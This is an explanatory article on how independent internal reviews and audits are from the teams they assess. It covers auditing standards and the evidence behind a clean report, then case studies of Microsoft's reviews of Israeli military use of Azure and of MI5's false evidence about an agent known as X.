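# Independence of internal reviews and audits from the teams they assess

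## What makes a review independent, and what its result can show

In an internal review, an organisation examines its own work, usually to find out whether a programme broke a rule, missed a safety requirement or did something that managers had denied. For secret or safety-critical work, this may be the only review anyone does. Microsoft, Britain's Security Service (MI5), the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the aircraft maker Boeing and three developers of advanced AI (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have all relied on reviews of their own work. The trouble with such reviews is that the reviewer rarely knows at the start how a secret or highly technical programme works. They have to learn it from the people who run it, who also have the most to lose from a bad finding.

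The reviewed team is the group whose programme, system or conduct the review assesses. An attestation is a statement by that team that the reviewer accepts without a separate check. Official documents often call it "an assurance", which makes it sound more reliable than it is. A self-attestation is a whole organisation's public or official statement about its own conduct or safety that nobody outside the organisation has checked. Direct evidence means records, logs, tests or interviews that the reviewer obtains without the reviewed team choosing them. The mandate is the written terms that set what a review may examine, what it may conclude and to whom it reports.

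Internal audit is narrower than internal review. It is a permanent function that checks an organisation's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. An external review is done by people employed outside the organisation, whoever commissions and pays them. External reviewers therefore vary in how independent they are of management, since they can be a regulator's inspectors or a law firm that the chief executive picked, briefed and paid.

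### The three lines model

Many organisations divide these roles using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the internal auditors' professional body. In the current version (IIA, 2020), the first line is the people who deliver the product or service and manage the risks that come with it. The second line is specialists in fields such as legal compliance, information security or quality assurance, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit is the third line and examines the other two. A governing body, normally the board, sits above all three, and external assurance providers are outside the organisation. When the IIA (2020) renamed the model, previously called the Three Lines of Defense, it explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence.

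When a compliance department reviews a programme, it works from the second line, and the IIA says such roles are "never fully independent from management". The reason is that second-line advice and challenge feed into management's own decisions. Compliance staff are still not auditors even if the chief compliance officer reports directly to the board, as regulators of financial institutions sometimes require.

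The IIA sets stricter conditions for internal audit. The governing body should hire and fire the chief audit executive, approve and fund the audit plan, and meet with that executive without management present. Auditors should have unrestricted access to the people, resources and data they need. They should also decline to give assurance on any activity for which internal audit "has current, or has had recent, responsibility". For example, if the chief audit executive has been running part of the compliance programme, the governing body has to get assurance on that part from a qualified third party. The profession's fuller rulebook, the IIA's *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect on 9 January 2025. It has 15 principles, each with requirements and examples of evidence an audit function can use to show that it conforms.

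This design is weaker where the chief executive sits on the governing body or even chairs it, which the IIA acknowledges may happen in some jurisdictions. An auditor who reports to such a board reports in part to the most senior of the managers under audit. The chief audit executive may also answer to a senior manager for administrative purposes, a term broad enough to cover considerable influence over the audit.

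### Position and evidence

The IIA's conditions cover both the reviewer's position, through accountability to the board and freedom from interference, and the reviewer's evidence, through access to people and data. A reviewer can have an independent position without access to the evidence, or access without an independent position.

Suppose the board of a chemical company wants to know whether the pressure-relief valves at one of its plants would open when they should. The maintenance crew believes they would. The board hires an outside consultant for a fixed fee and promises to publish whatever the consultant finds. The consultant spends a day with the head of maintenance, receives a signed statement that the crew has tested every valve, and reports that the plant is in order. Nobody at the plant could have pressured the consultant, but the finding only repeats the head of maintenance's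 claim.

Suppose a technician in the plant's quality office picks thirty valves at random from the engineering drawings, removes them and tests them on a bench. Her result doesn't depend on what anyone tells her. But she reports to the plant manager, who is responsible for the valves, writes her appraisal and can rewrite her report before the board sees it.

A reviewer has independence of position when those responsible for the programme do not appoint, pay, promote or overrule them, and independence of evidence when they can reach a finding without relying on the reviewed team's word. The consultant has only the first, and the technician only the second. The consultant will miss a lie, or an honest mistake by a crew that believes its valves are fine. The technician will find the faulty valves, but her finding may not get past the plant manager, and either failure leaves the board with a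 clean report.

A reviewer's independent position is easier to advertise than its independent access to evidence. An organisation can truthfully announce that it hired an outside firm, but to judge the evidence, readers need to find out which records the firm examined and who chose them. An independent position still helps a reviewer get evidence, because a reviewer with the board's backing can demand the logs and protest if refused.

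### What auditing standards require

Financial auditors always face this problem, because much of what they examine comes from the company they are auditing. They follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and national regulators adopt. The standards apply to audits of financial statements, so a law firm investigating a secret programme has no duty to follow them. They are still useful here because they describe carefully how far an auditor can rely on what a manager says.

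ISA 580 covers written representations, which are written statements by management that confirm certain matters or support other evidence. The UK edition is *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator. Paragraph 4 describes these statements as necessary evidence but adds that "they do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own". The Irish regulator, IAASA, kept this wording in *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2018). "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The next sentence of the FRC text says that even reliable representations do not change the nature or extent of the other evidence that the auditor obtains.

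Auditors still ask management for written statements, partly because some facts are out of their reach. An auditor cannot conclude that management has handed over all the relevant information without asking whether it has. A written request may also prompt managers to think harder than they would in conversation, and a refusal is a warning sign. If a statement conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must try to resolve the conflict. If that fails, the auditor must reconsider management's integrity and competence, and therefore the reliability of the evidence in general. If the doubts about integrity are serious enough, or management withholds the core statements, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means reporting that no opinion is possible.

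ISA 500 ranks the kinds of evidence. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020) offers several generalisations and warns that each has important exceptions:

- Evidence is more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the organisation.
- Evidence from inside is more reliable when the organisation has effective controls over how staff prepare and keep it.
- What the auditor obtains directly, for example by watching staff apply a control, is better than what the auditor hears in answer to a question about the control.
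- Documents are better than oral accounts, so that a record written during a meeting outranks somebody's later recollection of it.
- Originals are better than copies.

A reviewer who interviews the head of a programme about what happened two years ago therefore gets evidence that is near the bottom of the scale on most counts. According to the FRC text, observation is also limited, because it covers only the moment when it takes place and people may do a task differently when an auditor is in the room.

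Under the same standard, inquiry may produce evidence that something is wrong, but inquiry alone "ordinarily does not provide sufficient audit evidence of the absence" of a material error, or of whether controls work. This matters a great deal for reviews of misconduct. A team that admits a breach is speaking against its own interest, so the admission carries weight, whereas an innocent team, a guilty team and a team that doesn't know what happened would all deny it.

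The direction of a test also limits what it can show. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can check the debts recorded in its books. To look for debts the company has left out, the auditor has to start from unpaid invoices, later payments and the suppliers' own statements. Similarly, a reviewer who asks a team for a list of its projects and inspects every project on it learns nothing about a project the team left off.

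The rules are still changing. The IAASB's revised standard on fraud requires auditors to design procedures that are not biased towards confirming or contradicting management's claims (*ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet*, 2025). In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revising ISA 500, with stronger requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable. Consultation runs until 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027.

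### How far a clean report should reassure

The value of a clean report depends on how likely the review was to find a breach if there was one. The following calculation illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

If 20 of 100 programmes have broken the rules, the chance of a breach in a programme picked at random is 20% before any review. A reviewer with good access to logs and records who detects 90% of breaches would catch 18 of the 20 and miss 2. If the reviewer never reports a breach that did not happen, the 80 compliant programmes also get clean reports, so 2 of the 82 clean reports are wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a breach from 20% to about 2.4%.

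If the reviewer instead relies on attestation, the review finds a breach only when the team knows about it and is willing to admit it. If half of the teams with a breach know about it, and two in five of those admit it, the review detects 20% of breaches, catching 4 and missing 16. Of the 96 clean reports, 16 are wrong. A clean report could have the same wording as one from the previous review, but it lowers the chance of a breach only from 20% to 16.7%, which hardly justifies the review.

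In general, if *p* is the chance of a breach before the review and *d* is the share of breaches that the review detects, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a breach after a clean report:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

When *d* is zero, the formula returns *p*, so the reader learns nothing from the review. The assumption about false alarms makes little difference here. If the thorough reviewer accused one innocent programme in ten, the 2.4% would become 2.7%.

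The starting figure affects the result more, and it is the one people are likely to argue about. If leaked documents had already raised the chance of a breach to 50%, a clean report would lower it to 9.1% with a review that detects 90% of breaches, but only to 44.4% with one that detects 20%. An attestation-based review can do less to counter outside evidence of a breach as that evidence gets stronger.

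Organisations sometimes respond to doubt by ordering another review, but whether this helps depends on where the second reviewer gets the evidence. If the same witnesses tell the same story, the second clean report follows automatically from the first, and the chance of a breach stays at 16.7%. Treating ten such reviews as independent checks would wrongly put the chance at 2.6%, about as low as after one thorough review, although nothing had been learned after the first. If the second reviewer instead uses a separate set of records and detects 70% of the breaches that the first one missed, on average 4.8 of the 16 remain among 84.8 clean reports, and the chance falls to 5.7%. The FRC text likewise states that more evidence may not make up for poor quality, and that consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items taken one by one.

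A narrow mandate separately weakens a review. If the thorough reviewer can look at only half of the places where a breach could lie, and breaches are equally likely in either half, detection drops from 90% to 45%. The review catches 9 breaches out of 20 and misses 11, so after a clean report the chance of a breach is still 12.1%. Working harder within the mandate barely lowers that chance, which would be 11.1% even if the reviewer found every breach in the permitted half.

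The same calculation covers dependence of position, because the board can't distinguish a suppressed finding from a fault that nobody found. If the technician with the test bench detects 90% of faults and her plant manager suppresses half of her findings, the review that reaches the board has an effective detection rate of 45%, and the result is again 12.1%.

Real reviews do not come with a detection rate, and a reader cannot estimate one precisely. A reader can still judge it roughly by asking what these reviewers would have seen, but did not, if the breach had happened. Sometimes the answer is specific, such as an entry in a server log that the reviewers pulled themselves. If the only answer is that somebody would have told them, the detection rate is probably low.

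### "We found no evidence" and "there was no breach"

Public statements often use "We found no evidence of a breach" and "There was no breach" interchangeably, but only the second is a claim about the programme. The first describes a search, and a reviewer who had opened no files and asked no questions could truthfully say it.

In the attestation example, the reviewers could truthfully write "we found no evidence" in all 96 clean reports. If they wrote "there was no breach" instead, 16 of the reports would be false. Replacing the first wording with the second, as a press release or a minister's summary might, adds a claim that the review may not support.

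Failing to find a problem is evidence that it is not there, and the better the search, the stronger the evidence. If a review has a 90% chance of detecting a problem, finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists from 20% to 2.4%, and a decision-maker could reasonably act on that. Reviewers who report finding nothing should also state what their mandate left out, which records they obtained for themselves, which statements they took on trust, and what they asked for but did not get.

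Besides giving a clean report or a bad one, financial auditors can report that they could not get enough evidence. Under the FRC text, an auditor who cannot establish whether outside information is reliable, and has no other way to get enough evidence, may have to address a limitation on scope in the audit report. Under ISA 580, the auditor may have to disclaim an opinion altogether. A one-off review has a comparable outcome only if its mandate provides for one. Otherwise, a reviewer who could not get the facts can write little except that no evidence came to light, and readers will tend to take that as an acquittal.

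### The case for internal review

What a review can show depends on how well it detects problems, and outsiders do not automatically detect more. One of the exceptions in the FRC text is a source that is independent of the organisation but unreliable because it is not knowledgeable. Someone who has worked in a company for ten years knows which database holds the real figures, what the project used to be called, and which engineer moved to another department after an argument. An outside firm may need weeks to learn as much, and it will learn some of it from the team it is reviewing. The IIA similarly says of internal auditing that independence "does not imply isolation", and that auditors need regular contact with management to understand what they are auditing.

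Internal reviewers can also start the same day, without a contract or a confidentiality agreement. This can sometimes save evidence, since, as the FRC text notes, some electronic information cannot be retrieved after a certain period. They can also examine a programme before it launches and return every few months. Internal reviews cost less too, so an organisation can review more programmes. In the example of 100 programmes with 20 breaches, suppose that the organisation can afford either external reviews of 10 programmes, picked at random, with 90% detection, or internal reviews of all 100 with 30% detection. The external reviewers would find 1.8 breaches on average and the internal reviewers 6, although each clean report from an internal review would be much weaker evidence that the programme had no breaches.

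The strongest argument that intelligence services and technology companies can make for internal review is that it protects secrets. Every outsider who learns the identity of an informant, the details of a weapon or the contents of a customer's files could leak them. An organisation may be right to refuse that risk, in which case the practical alternative to an internal review is no review. But secrecy also makes an internal reviewer's errors harder to catch. If the work is open, a journalist, a court or a competitor may notice a mistake, but if it is secret, there may be nobody able to notice, and the mistake can stand for years.

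However much access internal reviewers have, their employment by the organisation remains a problem. According to the FRC text on experts who help management prepare its accounts, being an employee is always a threat to objectivity, and an employed expert is not ordinarily more likely to be objective than any other employee. Outside experts may be less exposed to intimidation, but fees and friendships can still bias them, and safeguards cannot remove every threat. An organisation with good reasons to keep a review in-house can still let the reviewer retrieve logs without asking the team for them, and can have the report sent to the board before the programme's managers can edit it.

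## Microsoft's reviews of Israeli military use of its cloud, 2025–2026

In 2025 Microsoft twice investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure, the cloud platform on which customers store data and run software in Microsoft's data centres, with outside help both times. After the first review, Microsoft said publicly in May that it had found no evidence of harm or of broken rules. By late September the second review had found enough evidence for Microsoft to switch off some of the military's services. Microsoft says it does not open customers' files in this type of investigation, so the difference between the two results must come from something other than the contents of those files.

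### The May 2025 statement

Microsoft employees had been protesting about the company's Israeli contracts. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence gathered through mass surveillance (recounted in Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*). Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm for "additional fact-finding".

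Microsoft published the result of its review on 15 May 2025. After "interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents", Microsoft (2025) reported finding no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI products to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service.

Microsoft gave readers little information with which to judge the search. Biesecker and colleagues noted that it did not name the outside firm or release the firm's report, and that it did not answer when they asked whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military. Microsoft also did not say which employees the reviewers had questioned or who had chosen the documents. The Guardian's sources say that the reviewers relied in part on assurances from Microsoft staff based in Israel, which Microsoft has not confirmed. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research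 organisation, goes further in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), stating that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". IHRB gives no source for this judgement, and just before making it, describes concealment by staff as only a possibility.

Microsoft stated two exclusions. It cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or how the ministry uses its government cloud, which other companies supply. These are large gaps for a claim about harm, because an officer choosing a target would probably be working on the military's own systems. Microsoft wrote that militaries typically use their own software, or that of defence suppliers, for surveillance and operations of this kind. Microsoft also refused to open customer content. It didn't mention this third limit in May, but its president later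 described it as the normal rule.

### The Guardian's report and the second review

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published a joint investigation with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls onto Microsoft's Azure cloud. The journalists interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. These suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Three intelligence sources said that the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza.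 Several sources said that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company had never been aware of such surveillance, "including through the external review it commissioned". Microsoft was citing its earlier clean result as a defence against the new allegation. But if the reviewers had mostly asked Microsoft's own staff, their result added little to the company's denial.

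On 15 August Microsoft appointed the US law firm Covington & Burling, with a technical consulting firm working under it, because the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September, before Covington had finished its work, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting" and had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, came out on 4 June 2026 and reported that the factual findings "remain the same".

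The two reviews differed somewhat in scope. In May, Microsoft reported on harm to people and on compliance with its terms. Covington looked into mass surveillance of civilians, which those terms prohibit. The September result therefore undercuts Microsoft's earlier statement about compliance. It does not affect the statement about harm, because Microsoft has published nothing from Covington's work on whether the recordings helped anyone choose a target.

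### Why the second review found more

Smith said the second review used financial statements, internal documents, and email and messaging communications, "among other records". The most specific evidence he described was the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. A cloud company meters storage to bill for it, so it can tell how much a customer keeps in each region without opening a file. The reviewers therefore did not need anyone in the Israeli office to confirm those figures. The emails and messages were also better evidence than interviews, because they were written before anyone was asking questions.

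The first review's failure is hard to blame on the privacy rule, because Covington worked under the same rule. The documents that the Guardian obtained were also Microsoft's own, and they were already in the company's files when the first reviewers were assessing documents. Some described a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Others, from 2023, contained an estimate that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

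The first reviewers seem to have lacked a question specific enough to show them which records to check. "Has anyone used Azure to harm people in Gaza?" is too broad for that. The Guardian's report gave a military unit, a country, a quantity of data, a type of file and an approximate starting date, most of which a reviewer could check against records.

Interviews could also have misled the first reviewers without anyone lying. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were "not supposed to be told exactly what it is", although they could easily guess once they heard that Unit 8200 had run out of server space for audio files. Such an executive could truthfully tell a lawyer that nobody had said what the files were. A keyword search for the unit's name might have missed some of what Microsoft's engineers wrote, because they had instructions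 not to use the name, according to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* Microsoft denies that the project was secret and says that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity.

Still, the precision of the Guardian's report can't be the whole explanation, because the first reviewers had leads of their own. Before the May statement, the AP had reported that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to a later AP story reposted by Value the Markets as *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. That gave the reviewers the unit's name and some accounts to start from. Microsoft has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether the reviewers failed to follow this up or did so and saw nothing they considered a breach.

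In his message, Smith thanked the Guardian and said its reporting drew partly on sources outside Microsoft, who had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

### What the records could not show

Storage figures show how much data was held and where, but not what it contained. The Guardian's reporting equated 11,500 terabytes with roughly 200 million hours of audio, which implies about 128 kilobits per second. Standard telephone audio needs half that rate, so the same storage could hold 400 million hours of calls. If the data were mostly drone video, it would contain far fewer hours of calls. +972 Magazine acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the total belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

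A reviewer can still rule some things out using only the volume of data shown in billing records. Before it used Azure, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it classed as suspects. If all 200 million hours were calls by 50,000 such suspects, each would account for 4,000 hours, or an hour a day for eleven years. So if the data was audio and most of it belonged to the unit, the unit must have been recording far more people than its suspects. To determine whether those two conditions hold, somebody has to look at the files or find messages that describe them. Microsoft has not said whether Covington found any such messages.

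The use of the recordings in military operations is even harder to check. The claim about airstrikes rests on three anonymous intelligence sources. A recording on a server does not show who listened to it before a strike, and evidence of that would be in the military's records or its officers' memories. Opening the files could have answered the question about surveillance, but it would have left the question about military operations mostly open.

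Microsoft has not published a finding from its second review on what the ministry stored. It has said only that evidence supports "elements" of the reporting, and the two it has named are the storage in the Netherlands and the AI services. Its decision to disable those services suggests that it believed more than this. Critics sometimes attribute more to the review than Microsoft has published. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement to Microsoft's shareholders, says the review found that the Israeli military used the cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians.

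### The privacy rule and the alternatives to it

Smith explained the limit by saying that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. He based both principles on privacy as a fundamental right, but here they conflicted. The second protected the ministry as a customer, while the people whose calls were allegedly in the files were not customers and had no say.

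There is still a good case for the rule, because hospitals, banks and governments keep files on Azure trusting Microsoft not to read them. If Microsoft opened one customer's files because of a newspaper report, other customers would reasonably worry about theirs. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones, if companies often cut off their access. Inspections would presumably have the same effect. If an agency moved to its own servers, Microsoft would, by its own account, be unable to see anything the agency did there.

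However, Microsoft could have learned more without reading everything, for example by examining metadata, meaning records about the files rather than their contents. Logs might show file formats and sizes, how fast new files arrive, and whether the customer sends them on for transcription or translation. If millions of short audio files arrived around the clock and then went to an Arabic transcription service, they would be hard to explain as anything except intercepted calls. Covington may have looked at such logs, since it had technical help and Smith's list of records was open-ended, but Microsoft hasn't said so. Some metadata, such as file names, is itself sensitive, and a contract might treat it as customer content. Metadata also would not show whether a particular call belonged to a suspect or to a passer-by.

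Microsoft could also have asked the customer for permission, but an intelligence service would probably refuse regardless of what it was storing, so a refusal would tell Microsoft little. Microsoft instead took the weaker step of giving the ministry's representatives an opportunity to provide information showing that their use of the disabled services complied with the terms. It has not published what they provided, if anything. Any answer would have been the ministry's own account of its conduct, and the military's public statements give little reason to rely on that. After the August report, a military spokesperson told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not helping the military to store or process data and had not done so before. This is difficult to reconcile with Microsoft's evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands.

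The most promising option was an inspector whom both sides accepted, with an Israeli security clearance if necessary. The inspector could have examined a random sample of files and answered one agreed question, such as whether they were recordings of civilians' phone calls, without passing anything else to Microsoft. This would have settled most of the question about content with fairly little loss of privacy for the customer. But the two sides would need to agree to the inspection in their contract, before any dispute, with loss of the service as the penalty for refusal. Once a dispute has begun, the customer has a strong reason to stall and can move the data in the meantime. Berger cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said that the unit had backed up its data before Microsoft cut off access. Microsoft refers to reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing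 cloud. Keeping the files in place for an inspector would also have required Microsoft to continue hosting what it suspected was mass surveillance until the inspection was finished.

### How independent Covington was

The title of Microsoft's final account calls Covington's work an "External Investigation", but the text describes it as a "second attorney-directed internal investigation". Both descriptions are partly accurate, because Covington's lawyers are not Microsoft employees, but Microsoft chose and retained them, kept customer content out of the investigation and decided what to publish. Because attorneys directed the investigation, Microsoft may be able to withhold Covington's full findings even from a court, since US law generally lets clients keep their lawyers' confidential advice private. After the factual work, at Microsoft's request, Covington also advised the company on how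 to improve its processes.

Covington reached a finding that its client, Microsoft, can't have wanted, which counts in Covington's favour. The finding contradicted what Microsoft had told the public four months earlier and damaged Microsoft's business with a large customer. A company that publishes a finding against itself deserves some belief, just as a team does when it admits a breach.

That credit doesn't extend to the questions on which Microsoft published no finding. The most sensitive is what its senior executives knew. According to +972 Magazine, the leaked documents have Nadella calling the partnership "critical" at the 2021 meeting. Microsoft replied that he was there for only ten minutes and that allegations of leadership involvement in the surveillance project are false. The final summary doesn't address the subject, so the public has only Microsoft's own statements. The summary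 also doesn't mention any board committee to which Covington reported, an arrangement that would have put some distance between the lawyers and the executives.

In August 2025 Microsoft promised to share the factual findings with the public. Investor Advocates for Social Justice argue that the June summary breaks this promise because it explains neither the method nor the specific findings. The complaint about method is a little too strong, since Microsoft did disclose which kinds of records the reviewers used and which they did not open. The complaint about findings is fair, because Microsoft does not give quantities, dates for the ministry's use of the storage, the number of interviews or the reason the first review reached a different result. Outsiders therefore cannot check any step of Covington's reasoning.

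### What staff in Israel could tell headquarters

Microsoft later investigated its Israeli branch, again according to press reports. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, published by the Israeli business newspaper Globes on 11 May 2026, describes a team from abroad that had arrived several weeks earlier to examine the sales department responsible for the ministry. The branch's general manager, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after the investigation, and several managers in its governance department had also left. Globes reports a claim that local management had not been fully transparent with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. It also reports that the inquiry had spread beyond Unit 8200 to other units.

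Ynet likewise reports that the team was checking how reliably the branch had reported to global management. Globes reports that Microsoft France has taken over running the branch, but company sources denied this to Ynet. Microsoft has confirmed very little of this. In an announcement quoted by The National (2026), it said that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the branch's growth under him. It declined to respond to Globes and, as The Decoder (2026) points out, left the departures out of the June summary.

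Haimovich may therefore have withheld nothing. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group founded by former employees, accused Microsoft of trying to conceal its own actions, and an account that blames the subsidiary does suit headquarters. But if Globes is right about the governance managers, the people who left included those whose job was presumably to challenge the sales team, the second line in the IIA's model. A reviewer in the United States would normally have asked them to check what the sales staff said.

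Employees in Israel may have had several reasons to say little. According to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use*, people familiar with the inquiry told the press that it examined "conflicting loyalties" between the company and the military after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It also found that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists there, so Microsoft was in effect asking them to give evidence about their own comrades.

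Security clearances create a different problem, which would affect even an employee loyal only to Microsoft. A clearance is a government's permission to handle its secrets, and the holder usually breaks the law by sharing those secrets with anyone who lacks one. For a Microsoft engineer with an Israeli clearance, this could include a manager at headquarters and a lawyer from Covington. Headquarters might therefore have no lawful way to learn from its own engineers what a project was for. An engineer might not even be free to admit that there was something to withhold, in which case a reviewer could not tell from the answers whether the engineer knew about the project.

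Microsoft has not said that clearances stopped anyone from informing headquarters. But Davies and Abraham (2026) reported for the Guardian, in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, that its new measures include changes to how it oversees employees with clearances from foreign governments. This suggests that the inquiry met the problem in some form. Reviewers can partly work around such restrictions. They can ask each employee, where the law allows, whether any legal duty limits their answers, and report how many said yes. They can also rely more on billing and usage records, which headquarters holds without needing a clearance. If these steps are not enough, the company can decline contracts whose purpose nobody at headquarters is allowed to know.

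### The follow-up measures and later developments

In the June summary Microsoft announced five measures, based on Covington's suggestions and its own ideas:

- It will strengthen the human rights review that it carries out before signing contracts related to national security.
- It will review how it oversees security clearances in certain countries outside the United States and make sure that employees understand how to handle the requirements.
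- It will periodically review its acceptable-use and national security policies, and how it applies them, as events or the scope of a project change.
- It will give employees more guidance on those policies and on when to pass a question upwards.
- It will give employees more ways to raise concerns, including anonymously.

None of these measures gives Microsoft or a third party a right to inspect what a customer stores. Microsoft promises clearer guidance on security clearances and continued compliance with local law, but it doesn't promise that headquarters will find out what cleared staff are working on. The main new reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review, was already seven months old. Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials* (2025) had announced it to shareholders in November. The channel would let an engineer in Israel bypass local managers, which might have helped in this case,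 but an engineer with a clearance still couldn't lawfully use it to report a secret. Investor Advocates for Social Justice argues that Microsoft may also have deterred reporting by firing four workers who had joined protests in 2025.

Since June, the dispute has moved to Microsoft's shareholders. In December 2025, a proposal for a report on how well Microsoft detects and prevents customers' misuse of its products won 26.34% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. The board opposed it, partly because third-party evaluations already existed, The National (2025) reported. Shareholders will vote on a similar proposal on 8 December 2026. Its backers hold more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million the year before, and the board again recommends a vote against, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

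The proposal's backers want a wider review than Covington's, which concerned one unit's alleged use of Azure. They count at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military. The day after the September announcement, Amnesty International (2025) had similarly called on Microsoft to investigate all its contracts and sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. The investors' statement also mentions a December 2025 filing by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and the shareholder proposal (IPJC, 2026) lists an EU data-protection matter among the risks that have already materialised. European data-protection authorities can order a company to hand over records, and Microsoft does not choose or pay them, so a formal investigation by one of them could test Covington's findings in a way that shareholders cannot.

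Any later review may have less evidence to examine. Globes cites estimates that Israeli defence units have moved a significant part of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry also has a contract for Microsoft software licences, worth about $125 million, that runs until 2027, according to Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*, which relays Middle East Eye's reporting. Software on the ministry's own machines does not generate bills for storage in the Netherlands, and Microsoft said in May 2025 that it cannot see how customers use such software.

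## MI5's false evidence about Agent X and the reviews that accepted it

Unlike Microsoft, which chose the law firm that reviewed its conduct, MI5 has a permanent outside reviewer. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects how public bodies use surveillance, informants and other covert methods. In 2022 IPCO's inspectors read an MI5 file and concluded, correctly, that an officer had told a BBC journalist a secret that MI5 claimed to have kept. MI5 denied it, and IPCO's final report accepted the denial. The error came to light only because the journalist had kept notes and recordings of his calls with the officer.

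The secret concerned a man known in court as X. The High Court judgment *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) sets out the BBC's allegations that X was a dangerous extremist who had abused two female partners, and that, to terrorise and control one of them, known as "Beth", he had told her he worked for MI5. He did work for MI5, as a covert human intelligence source, the official term for an informant or agent. According to Enikos' *Σκάνδαλο στην MI5*, a Greek article based on the BBC's reporting, X attacked Beth with a machete, and later, while the police were investigating him, MI5 helped him move abroad to continue working as an informant.

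MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny (NCND) that anyone is an agent. Confirming it could get the agent killed. Denials are dangerous too, because if MI5 denied it for some people and declined to comment on others, each refusal would suggest that the person was likely an agent. The policy therefore works only if MI5 gives the same non-answer every time. English courts generally respect the policy, but it has no special legal force, and the government has to justify it in each case. If MI5 had already told a BBC journalist that X was an agent, it would have had a much weaker case for keeping that fact secret from the BBC in court.

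### The calls and the denial

In June 2020 MI5's head of communications, whom the courts call Officer 2, telephoned the journalist, Daniel De Simone, who was preparing a broadcast. To persuade him to leave X out of it, Officer 2 told him that X was an agent. They spoke nine times, sometimes for 40 minutes or more. During the calls MI5 also broke the policy in relation to five other people De Simone was investigating.

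By late 2021 the BBC was planning a programme that would name X. In January 2022 the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, asked the High Court for an injunction to stop it. In support, a deputy director of MI5, "Witness A", stated that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's role in the June 2020 discussions. Witness A had not been on the calls. De Simone replied in a statement that this account did not match his recollection "in various respects".

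The court heard part of the case in secret, without the BBC or its lawyers. Special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance, represented the BBC's interests in those hearings, but after seeing the secret material they could not discuss it with the BBC without permission. They suspected that MI5 had broken its policy, and they sent eleven precise questions. They asked how Witness A could know what Officer 2 had said, what searches MI5 had made for notes, and whether everyone who had spoken to De Simone could give a statement.

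MI5's answers reached the special advocates five days before the main hearing. Carr and colleagues identify at least two that were apparently false. MI5 said that nobody had made notes of the discussions, but Officer 2 later told internal investigators that he "almost certainly" had made some and no longer had them. MI5 also denied having any policy of making notes of all calls with journalists, although its Media Engagement Policy required staff to file a written record of every contact with the media. Nobody had searched for notes, because Officer 2 had said there were none. MI5 considered a statement from Officer 2 himself neither necessary nor proportionate.

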